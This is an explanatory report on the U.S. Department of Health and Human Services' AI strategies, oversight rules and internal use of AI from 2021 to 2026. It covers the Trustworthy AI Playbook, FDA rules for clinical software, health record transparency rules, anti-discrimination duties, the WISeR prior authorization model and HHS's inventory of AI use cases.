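# The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services and Artificial Intelligence: Strategy and Oversight

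## HHS and its AI plans from 2021 to January 2025

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the federal department responsible for health care, public health, medical research and social services. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., its Secretary since 2025, oversees a budget of nearly $2 trillion, according to HHS. The department uses artificial intelligence (AI) in its own offices, regulates some of the software that doctors use, pays for care that involves AI, and funds AI research. Between January 2021 and January 2025, it published three main documents on AI, none of which had the force of law: a short strategy, a playbook for its own managers and a long strategic plan.

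### What HHS is and what it can do

The department does most of its work through its divisions, which are agencies with their own staff and often their own legal powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and medical devices, including some software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main public health insurance programs. Together with the insurance marketplace, these programs cover about half of all Americans, according to HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds and conducts biomedical research, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks and fights disease. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) prepares for health emergencies. Among the smaller offices, ASTP/ONC sets standards for electronic health record software, and the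 Office for Civil Rights enforces the federal rules on medical privacy and discrimination.

In December 2025, HHS asked the public how it could use regulation, reimbursement, and research and development to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. The FDA can keep an unsafe device off the market. CMS can decide whether and how public insurance pays for an AI-enabled service, which often determines whether a hospital buys it. NIH works through grants, and nearly 83% of its funding goes to research and research support outside its own laboratories. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025, citing a Supreme Court ruling, that an agency has only the authority Congress gives it. A wholly new power over AI therefore requires an act of Congress.

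HHS's documents on AI vary widely in what they can require. A division that wants to bind companies or hospitals normally writes a rule. According to HHS, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, usually takes comments for 60 days, and then issues a final rule that responds to the comments and amends the Code of Federal Regulations. A final rule has the force of law once it takes effect, generally 30 days after publication, or 60 days if its expected impact is $100 million or more.

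Guidance is weaker. It explains how an agency reads the law or what the agency expects to see, and it can usually skip the comment process. HHS said in a December 2020 rule that guidance "cannot bind regulated parties", but noted on its guidance website in January 2021 that a guidance document can bind where a law authorizes it or a contract incorporates it. A strategy is weaker still, since it only sets out what the department intends to do. An executive order is an instruction from the President that federal agencies must follow, but it does not by itself create duties for a hospital or a software company.

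### The first strategy and the new AI office

Two executive orders from President Trump's first term prompted HHS's AI planning. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 called on the government to maintain American leadership in AI. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 gave agencies nine principles to follow when designing, developing, buying or using AI. It also required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, excluding classified and sensitive ones.

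HHS responded within weeks with its seven-page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2021), published that January. In it, HHS described itself as a regulator, a purchaser of health care, a funder of research and a convener, and promised to use AI in each role, for example to help review grants for signs of waste and fraud. It planned an AI Council to turn the strategy into priorities, set performance indicators and report annually to the Secretary. Under the Council, a "community of practice" would bring together data scientists, programmers, health scientists and program leaders from all divisions to share tools and lessons.

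The Council was to support four areas: training the workforce, encouraging research and innovation, giving all divisions access to AI tools and data, and promoting ethical and trustworthy use. HHS set no budget, dates or numerical targets for any of them and left those to the Council, so the strategy alone gives outsiders little to measure progress against.

HHS also created an Office of the Chief AI Officer, with Oki Mek as its first head. *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) dates the office to December 2020, citing Mek's own career profile and a January 2021 news report on his appointment, but HHS later said it set up the office and the role in March 2021.

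### The Trustworthy AI Playbook

HHS published its *Trustworthy AI (TAI) Playbook* in September 2021. Mek called it "an initial step". HHS wrote it mainly for the leaders of its divisions and the managers of AI projects. The leaders were to use it when writing their own policies and weighing new investments, and the managers were to turn its principles into requirements for a system before anyone built it. The people who would use the finished tools were a secondary audience.

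The authors condensed the nine principles of Executive Order 13960 into six:

- Fair and impartial: internal and external checks help ensure that a system treats people equitably.
- Transparent and explainable: people can understand how a system uses their data and reaches decisions, and its workings are open to inspection.
- Responsible and accountable: a policy names who answers for each part of the system, from its start to its retirement.
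- Safe and secure: the system has protection against attacks and other risks of physical or digital harm.
- Privacy: nobody uses data beyond the purpose stated for it, and the data's owner or steward has approved the use.
- Robust and reliable: outputs are accurate and stay consistent with the original design.

HHS acknowledged that these aims can conflict. A more complex model may predict better but be harder to explain. Detailed explanations can also help an attacker, so project teams were to decide how to share them safely.

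The Playbook's main chapter divides an AI project into four phases, each with a review. Reviewers could approve the project, approve it with conditions or decline it.

| Phase | What the team does | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation and concept | Defines the need, compares AI with other options, estimates costs and risks | Business case review: is AI the right tool for this problem? |
| Research and design | Sets requirements, examines data, chooses methods | Initial risk review: what are the risks, and which tests must the model pass? |
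| Develop, train and deploy | Prepares data, builds and tests the model | Risk validation review: has the model met those conditions? |
| Operate and maintain | Monitors, retrains and eventually retires the system | Routine review, at least once a year: is the model still fit for its purpose? |

HHS suggested activities for all six principles in each phase. Many are ordinary good practice in government computing, adapted to AI. A system with a significant potential for harm should have a "sponsor", a federal employee responsible for its compliance, and a "custodian", who manages it day to day. Both should reconfirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the most critical systems. Teams should simulate attacks on the model before launch, strip or mask sensitive records before training, and watch for "data drift", a change in incoming data that makes an older model less accurate.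 HHS strongly recommended that independent reviewers test systems with a high potential impact.

An agency that buys a finished AI product knows less about how it was trained and is less able to change it afterwards. HHS therefore advised agencies to write access to data, design documents and test results into the contract. The final chapter of the guidance suggested questions for divisions with regulatory powers, such as how far algorithms in their field should be open to inspection.

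### Fairness in an imagined benefits program

Suppose an HHS division wants a model to read home care applications and flag the people in greatest need, so that caseworkers call them first.

In the first phase, the team must decide what the model should predict. Records of past medical spending already exist, but HHS used spending as an example of a measure that may disadvantage Black patients, because people with poor access to care spend less than others who are equally ill. The team should also ask whether the model's output will divert resources from particular groups and which discrimination laws apply.

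During research and design, the team looks for data fields that reveal a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, either directly or by proxy. A postal code can be such a proxy. It compares the ideal target, which is need, with the quantity that the model actually predicts. It consults affected communities, and it selects a fairness metric, a statistical comparison of the model's results across groups. One metric in the Playbook's examples is "equal odds". In its usual definition, a model meets this standard for groups A and B if

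P(flag | high need, A) = P(flag | high need, B), and
P(flag | no high need, A) = P(flag | no high need, B).

People in the same situation should have the same chance of being flagged, whatever their group. If 200 applicants in each group have high need, and the model flags 180 in group A and 140 in group B, the rates are 90% and 70%. The model fails this test even if its overall accuracy looks good.

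In the third phase, the team runs this test on the training data, the model and its outcomes. If it finds a gap, it can give some records more weight in training or return to the choice of target. A team that still uses spending to measure need when it runs the test will calculate its fairness metric against the wrong target, and the model may pass while the original bias remains. HHS asked teams to discuss any trade-off between fairness and accuracy with the people concerned, and to record and justify any decision to accept some bias.

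The checks continue after launch with the same metrics because applicants and laws change. At the yearly review, officials can pause or retire a model that no longer serves its purpose.

This sequence is sensible and catches the central mistake early, but its standard for passing is too vague. HHS asked whether a team had "sufficiently mitigated" bias but never defined how large a gap between groups is too large, or which metric suits which program. So two divisions could follow every step with the same home-care model and reach opposite conclusions.

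### What the Playbook could not compel

The Playbook stated that it was not a formal policy or standard. It "encouraged" divisions to assess existing systems and to read the document before starting new ones. A manager who skipped the fairness review broke no rule by doing so, but the executive order's principles, privacy and civil rights law, and the department's existing security approvals still applied. Outside companies and hospitals had no obligations under the Playbook.

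There is little evidence on its uptake, and nobody appears to have published a count of HHS projects that went through the four reviews. The closest study, by Lage and colleagues, examined a different document, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of nonbinding principles that the White House published in October 2022. Starting in October 2023, the researchers searched the public records of 15 federal departments for signs that the *Blueprint* had changed anything. Five departments, not including HHS, mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work in line with at least one of its principles, but the researchers could not link that work to the *Blueprint*, and much of it had begun earlier.

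Lage and colleagues used HHS as one of their examples of earlier work, citing the 2021 strategy and the Playbook. They also reported internal briefings on algorithmic bias and training sessions during 2022. This later activity is some evidence that HHS did not ignore the Playbook, but it is far from showing that any particular system became fairer or safer. Lage and colleagues concluded that direct executive orders probably influenced departments more than advisory principles did, though they called their study exploratory and relied on public records without interviews. If they are right, the Playbook's strongest source of authority was the executive order behind it.

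### Executive Order 14110 and the 2025 plan

President Biden issued a much broader order, Executive Order 14110, in October 2023. It directed HHS to form an AI Task Force within 90 days and gave the Task Force a year from its creation to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in health and human services. HHS also had to develop a strategy for judging the quality of AI tools in health care, a program to track clinical errors linked to AI, and a strategy for regulating AI in drug development. The executive order also addressed biosecurity through the screening of synthetic DNA purchases.

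In April 2024 HHS published an early set of recommendations on public benefits for the state, tribal, local and territorial governments that administer many of its programs. They covered how to choose, buy, design and manage automated systems for administering those programs. They would cover the imagined home-care model if a state ran it.

The Task Force's main response was the Strategic Plan of January 2025, which runs to more than 190 pages. It has four goals: to speed up innovation and adoption, to promote trustworthy development and responsible use, to widen access to AI technologies and resources, and to build a workforce that can use AI safely. These are close to the four areas of the 2021 strategy, but HHS now addressed the whole health and social services sector, including drug companies, hospitals, insurers and local governments, and assigned each of its own divisions a part.

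Five primary domains organize the Plan:

- medical research and discovery;
- the development, safety and effectiveness of medical products;
- health care delivery, including how it is financed;
- human services, such as support for families and older people;
- public health.

Each domain has a chapter on opportunities, risks and planned actions. Two more chapters apply across the domains. One covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, and the other covers HHS's internal operations, including governance, work processes and recruiting staff with AI skills.

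Some of the Plan's intended actions are fairly specific. In research, HHS planned to promote data standards and datasets that are ready for use with AI. CMS would work on determining when public insurance should cover AI-enabled services, which affects whether a tool has a market. The FDA would develop oversight in proportion to risk, both for products that contain AI and for AI used to help develop drugs. Much of the Plan's summary of actions is vaguer, with promises of "enhancing" collaboration or "supporting" governance that would be hard to judge as complete. The Chief AI Officer, whose office was by then housed with ASTP/ONC, was responsible for driving the Plan forward.

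By this point, HHS relied less on the Playbook's six principles. Its discussion of ethical use built on a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and on a recent HHS rule that required more transparency about algorithms in certified health record software. It used a newer set of five principles, under which AI should be fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A model is "effective" if it has shown benefits in real-world conditions, which is a more demanding test than the Playbook's requirement that it be consistent with its original design.

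HHS stated in a disclaimer at the front of the Plan that the document does not change or interpret any requirement under the main food, drug and public health laws or the FDA's regulations, is not guidance in the legal sense, and creates no rights or obligations for the public. Where existing powers fell short, the department would "seek new regulatory authorities where appropriate", which in practice means asking Congress.

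HHS had little chance to carry out the Plan. The administration changed ten days after its publication, on January 20, 2025, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, removing the Task Force's mandate for writing the Plan. Because the Plan was not binding, the new leadership did not have to repeal it, and in December 2025 HHS issued its own AI strategy, centered on the department's internal use of AI. The revocation did not undo the rules on clinical AI that HHS divisions had completed in 2023 and 2024. Undoing those rules requires a new rule, a court decision or an act of Congress.

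## Rules on AI in medical products, health records and insurance, 2019 to 2026

Many hospitals use an AI tool to predict sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. The tool typically runs inside the electronic health record, where it calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Quick treatment saves lives, but an inaccurate tool wastes the staff's attention and gives false comfort about the patients it misses. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from the record vendor Epic on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the findings and later revised the model.

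Four sets of HHS rules can affect an AI tool used in a hospital or the patient's later care. The FDA regulates the tool's maker if the software counts as a medical device. ASTP/ONC sets conditions for the health record vendor, and the Office for Civil Rights enforces the hospital's duty not to discriminate. CMS limits how some insurers may use their own algorithms.

### When the software is a device

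Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians advice about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, goes through the four conditions. An exempt product must meet all of them:

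- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

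A sepsis alert cannot easily meet the last condition, because a nurse with minutes to act cannot retrace how a model weighed dozens of variables. In September 2022, FDA guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Hospitals had already been using such models for years without FDA clearance. The agency authorized its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024.

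The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026. It had treated software that offers a single recommendation as a device, but it now intends not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without public comment. They also noted that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented it as a boost to AI innovation.

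Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift, since many existing policies remain. Both readings can be true, because only Congress can change the four conditions in the statute, but the FDA can decide which violations not to pursue.

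The sepsis alert benefits little in either case. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software can still fall under FDA oversight if its use is time-critical. A developer would have a better claim to the exemption if it replaced the alarm with a daily list that showed doctors which patients were at risk and why.

### How the FDA reviews a model that changes

The FDA traditionally reviewed medical devices as finished products. But an AI model can change whenever its maker retrains it, and requiring a new application for every update would be slow. The FDA proposed a solution in a discussion paper in April 2019 and followed it with an action plan in January 2021. In the plan, the agency promised guidance on planned changes, support for good machine learning practice, more transparency for patients, better methods for detecting bias, and pilot projects on monitoring devices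 in real use.

Congress wrote the predetermined change control plan into law in December 2022, and the FDA explained it in final guidance two years later. In the plan, which is submitted with the application, the maker describes the changes it intends to make to the product, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Suppose the FDA has cleared the sepsis tool with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have sepsis. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the model once a year on new records from adult wards. Before each release, the maker would test the new version on records kept out of training. The maker can release the update without a new FDA review if sensitivity stays at 80% or higher, false alarms do not increase and the tool performs no worse for any patient group. A version that fails the test is not released,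 and a version for children needs a new submission because it lies outside the plan.

In January 2025 the FDA published two draft guidances on AI. One of them covers devices over their whole life. It advises makers on describing their data, reporting results for different patient groups and monitoring performance after sale, and includes a sample "model card", a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs.

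The other draft concerns AI that produces evidence about drugs. It would apply, for example, if a company testing a new sepsis drug used a model to decide which trial participants need round-the-clock monitoring. The FDA proposed seven steps: define the question, define the model's role, assess the risk, plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate for that role. Risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that alone decides who goes without that monitoring would need stronger evidence than one that only supplements a doctor's examination. The draft does not cover AI used to discover drugs.

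The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, had passed 1,200 entries by mid-2025 and has kept growing. A device can be cleared without any published clinical test. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorized devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%). Only 22 had gone through randomized trials. The makers may have given the FDA unpublished data, and many devices qualify through substantial equivalence to an older product. Still, a hospital choosing between two cleared sepsis tools can have little published evidence to compare.

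### What record vendors had to disclose

ASTP/ONC covered the sepsis tool through its certification of health record software, whether or not the FDA considered the tool a device. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products.

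The HTI-1 rule, which HHS announced in December 2023, added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) gives December 31, 2024, as the deadline for vendors. From then on, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis model, had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and funded the model, its intended patients, known risks, training data and validation results, and the plan for maintaining it. The vendor also had to manage the model's risks and publish a summary of how it did so. HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply with a weak model as long as it described the model properly.

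ASTP/ONC moved to undo this within a year. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposed deregulatory rule known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revised seven, and dropped the AI "model card" requirements. The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

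HHS released the final rule on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the office had scaled back its plans considerably. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34. It also put off decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it kept the cuts to AI disclosure. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule ends the 31 attributes and the risk management duty on December 28, 2026, just under two years after they took effect.

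HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the FDA and the civil rights rule. Nonalgorithmic reported that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

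The commenters had the better argument about the sepsis tool. A nurse answering an alert has no use for a description of training data, but a committee can use it to decide whether to buy the model, and can later check the vendor's promises against the results. The office was right that nobody had shown the disclosures improved care, although two years is a short time to show it. Hospitals that still want the information must now negotiate for it in their contracts, which is easier for large systems than for small rural hospitals.

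### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. HHS's rule of May 2024 applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", from AI models to paper flowcharts. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals and other covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

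HHS did not define a passing score. The Office for Civil Rights can judge a hospital's efforts by considering its size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A large teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a small clinic. If the sepsis model uses age, a hospital might compare missed cases among older and younger patients, then adjust the threshold or tell staff not to rely on a low risk score in the group where the model does worse.

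The general ban also covers a model that relies on a proxy for race, such as a postal code. The specific duty to look for risky tools does not clearly cover such a model, because that duty applies to tools with inputs that measure a protected trait.

The provisions on decision tools remained in force in late 2026, although a federal court in Mississippi had struck down other parts of the rule, on gender identity, in October 2025. Enforcement looks less certain because an executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without intent, which is the usual form of bias in a prediction model. HTI-5 also makes compliance harder by removing disclosures that were a ready source of information about a model's inputs.

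### Algorithms in private Medicare plans

Suppose a patient with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, survives sepsis but is too weak to go home. The doctor orders three weeks in a nursing facility, but the insurer's software predicts that similar patients leave after two.

A CMS rule issued in April 2023, which has applied to coverage since January 2024, bars Medicare Advantage insurers from ending payment for care based solely on an algorithm's prediction. Insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and judge medical necessity from the patient's own condition. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity. In a February 2024 memo, CMS confirmed that plans may use algorithms to help make these decisions if the decisions comply with the rule.

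CMS proposed more explicit duties on AI and equal access in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025. The existing limits therefore depend on general standards for coverage decisions, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a reviewer examined the patient's file or accepted the software's answer without checking it. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) cites a June 2026 report by HHS's inspector general on prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve treatment in advance. The report found that when patients or providers appealed denials of nursing facility admission, Medicare Advantage plans reversed nearly all of them. This suggests that many first reviews were poor, although people tend to appeal the strongest cases and the reversals do not prove that software caused the denials.

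### WISeR and traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has used prior authorization sparingly. On January 1, 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year test of much wider use in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model applies to more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including spinal steroid injections, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It excludes emergency care. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited an estimate that the model could affect 6.4 million patients.

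According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's watchdog agency, a doctor can either request approval in advance or provide the service and face a review before Medicare pays. Either way, the private technology company assigned to the state does the review with the help of AI or similar tools. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and can ask to speak with another clinician. If the doctor provides the service after a refusal, Medicare denies the claim and the usual appeals apply.

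The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to EFF. The calculation in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from average regional spending on the service and applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. If the discounted amount were $2,000 and the rate 20%, the company would earn $400 for a refusal before the quality adjustment.

CMS added several checks. A company receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can cut payments for errors or delays. These checks weaken the incentive to refuse justified requests but do not remove it, because the company still keeps its payment when the doctor or patient gives up on such a request.

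The first months went badly. EFF sued for CMS's records, and Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, presented about 1,000 pages as evidence of delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, released over 800 more in October. They included letters from CMS to four of the six companies, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, summarized:

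| Company and state | Problem raised by CMS, February to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting decision letters, some for 23 days; the limit for an initial decision was three days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working after an extended deadline |

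Genzeon accepted responsibility and reported that it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start. The letters show that CMS was watching its contractors, but they do not establish that patients lost needed care. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, also reported by Hanson, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. That month CMS postponed two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

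The best available figures on decisions come from Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physician review therefore led to approval for 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first. EFF's complaint, as described by AASM, a sleep medicine association, contrasts the 84% with a national approval rate of 92% in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is weak because CMS chose WISeR's services for suspected overuse.

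CMS has a reasonable case for acting, because Medicare pays for care that does patients no good. Even Yaver, a critic of WISeR, cites estimates that such care costs the country more than $100 billion a year. In its Federal Register notice (2025), CMS pointed to an earlier prior authorization program for routine ambulance rides, which had not increased emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But those rides are a much narrower service, and the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims are paid for their costs and get no share of the savings.

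EFF argues that AI recommendations can sway the clinicians who are supposed to check them. The AI's role in the decisions is also unclear. An engineer interviewed for Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* claimed that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no role. CMS could settle much of this by publishing, for each company, how often the software and the human reviewers disagree and how often refusals are overturned on appeal.

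WISeR's legal basis is also in dispute. HHS described the notice that launched WISeR as guidance, but GAO concluded in May 2026 that it was a rule because it changed the obligations of doctors and patients. GAO said HHS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, a motion to take up a repeal failed in the Senate, 46–50. A House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR in 2025 and again in June 2026, but neither ban became law. Opponents will have another chance to seek a ban when the current stopgap funding expires on December 11, 2026.

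### What no HHS rule reaches

If a version of the sepsis tool qualifies for the decision support exemption, the FDA does not review it. From December 28, the certification program no longer requires the record vendor to describe the tool or manage its risks. The hospital's specific federal duty concerns discrimination. No HHS rule specifically requires anyone to test whether the tool works on that hospital's patients or to keep measuring its accuracy, and the Michigan researchers who found the weaknesses of Epic's model examined it voluntarily.

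FDA clearance closes only part of this gap. Makers of cleared devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but a missed alert is hard to recognize as a device failure because the patient appears to have died of an infection. HTI-1's disclosure rules did not cover models built by a hospital's own data scientists from the start.

Other software can affect the same patient without falling under any of these rules. Many hospitals use AI to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and HHS sets no accuracy standard for this software. If it leaves out the patient's chills, the sepsis model works from an incomplete record. A person at home with a fever may ask a general-purpose chatbot whether to go to the hospital, and the FDA's authority over the answer depends largely on whether its maker intended the chatbot for medical use.

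CMS's limits on algorithmic denials also apply only to Medicare Advantage. They do not protect patients with employer insurance, which is overseen mainly by the Department of Labor or state regulators.

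## The 2025 strategy, HHS's own use of AI and the inquiry into clinical AI

HHS dated its current AI strategy September 30, 2025, and published it on December 4. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill issued it with Clark Minor, who was both Chief Information Officer and acting Chief AI Officer. They were responding to OMB memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to adopt AI faster and control its riskiest uses. The strategy is about a tenth as long as the January 2025 plan. In a press release, HHS (2025) described the strategy as a first step.

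### OneHHS and the five pillars

HHS's divisions had long run their technology separately, which the department blamed for duplicated spending and poor sharing. Under the approach it calls OneHHS, the divisions would pool data, computing power, models and test environments wherever the law allows. For example, if CMS had a good tool for summarizing long documents, the FDA could reuse it instead of paying for another. Divisions could still build or buy tools for their own specialized work.

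The strategy has five pillars:

- Governance and risk management: a department-wide board, a public inventory of AI uses and stricter controls on high-impact AI.
- Infrastructure: the shared data, computing and models, with a preference for American-made technology and open standards.
- Workforce: training for each type of job, approved AI assistants and a "try-first" culture.
- Research: reproducible methods, and open models and datasets where they are lawful and safe.
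- Care and public health: AI tools for problems such as heart disease, diabetes and overdoses.

HHS suggested measures of progress for every pillar, from the share of high-impact tools with a completed assessment to the number of deaths from sepsis, but set no targets or deadlines for them. Some would also be weak evidence of the strategy's effects. Sepsis deaths, for example, depend on many other things that happen in a hospital.

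Unlike the January 2025 plan, the new strategy does not make wider access to AI a goal, and it mentions civil rights mainly in connection with buying AI. But the safeguards for HHS's own tools have a firmer basis than anything in the January plan, because they rest on an OMB memorandum, M-25-21, that agencies must follow. They also differ less from Biden-era policy than the change in tone suggests. The Biden administration already required extra controls on "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and M-25-21 largely merged the two labels.

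### The rules for high-impact AI

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some kinds of AI are high-impact, including AI in medical devices and AI for biometric identification. Officials can decide that a particular tool is not high-impact, but they must keep track of these decisions.

If a tool keeps the label, the division must test it before launch, assess its likely impact and get an independent review. It must then monitor the tool in use and train the people who operate it. Where appropriate, anyone harmed by a decision must be able to appeal and have a human look at the case.

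In its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS gave its divisions until April 3, 2026, to apply these practices. After that date, a division had to stop using any noncompliant high-impact tool until the tool complied. The Chief AI Officer could grant waivers under a procedure that HHS had not yet written.

An AI Governance Board oversees all major decisions on AI. The Deputy Secretary leads it, and its members are senior leaders from the divisions. The board has to meet only twice a year, so the Chief AI Officer and the divisions' own staff make most of the daily decisions.

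### What the inventory shows

HHS listed 271 AI uses for fiscal 2024, up from 163 the year before. According to HHS's breakdown, 104 were in operation, 16 had been retired, and the rest were at earlier stages. In the strategy, HHS forecast about 70% more uses for fiscal 2025, while the compliance plan of the same date suggested the number might nearly double.

The actual figure was 447 use cases, up 65% and the most of any agency, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reported that more than half were pilots or had not yet started. The FDA's uses grew by 148%, the fastest among the large divisions, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis covered in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*.

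HHS marked just two of the 447 uses as high-impact. Other agencies with large inventories differ widely:

| Agency | AI uses reported for 2025 | Marked high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | 447 | 2 (under 1%) |
| NASA | 425 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 (59%) |
| Department of Justice | 314 | 36% |

HHS's low figure is harder to understand than NASA's because HHS deals with health and vulnerable children. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found 13 more uses that HHS had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. One of them processes reports about the safety of migrant children who have left the department's care. In 2024 HHS described a very similar tool that recommended which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 entry lists only extracting information from the reports and checking that they are complete, and HHS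 reasoned that such output is not a principal basis for a decision.

That reasoning is plausible for a tool that only copies facts into a table, although a fact it misses could still delay help for a child. Another entry is harder to defend because HHS did not even presume that the AI tool was high-impact. HHS planned to have it read the essays of applicants for health care scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring", so a low first score could keep an application from getting a careful reading.

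Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid the safeguards. HHS's published reasons are about two sentences each, too short for outsiders to tell, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. The classification matters because the April deadline applied only to high-impact AI. HHS listed both of its high-impact tools as not yet deployed, so the shutdown rule applied to almost no tools in use. However, HHS also wrote in the entry for one of them, an identity-checking system at CMS, that a contractor began using it in 2024.

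Privacy is also difficult to check. The law requires agencies to assess technologies that collect personal information and publish the assessments, but only one entry in the inventory showed where to find an assessment.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Elsa

HHS gave all its employees access to ChatGPT in September 2025. The announcement, published in 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*, barred them from entering Social Security numbers, bank details, classified information or trade secrets. It allowed "non-sensitive" personal information without defining the term, so each employee had to decide what qualified.

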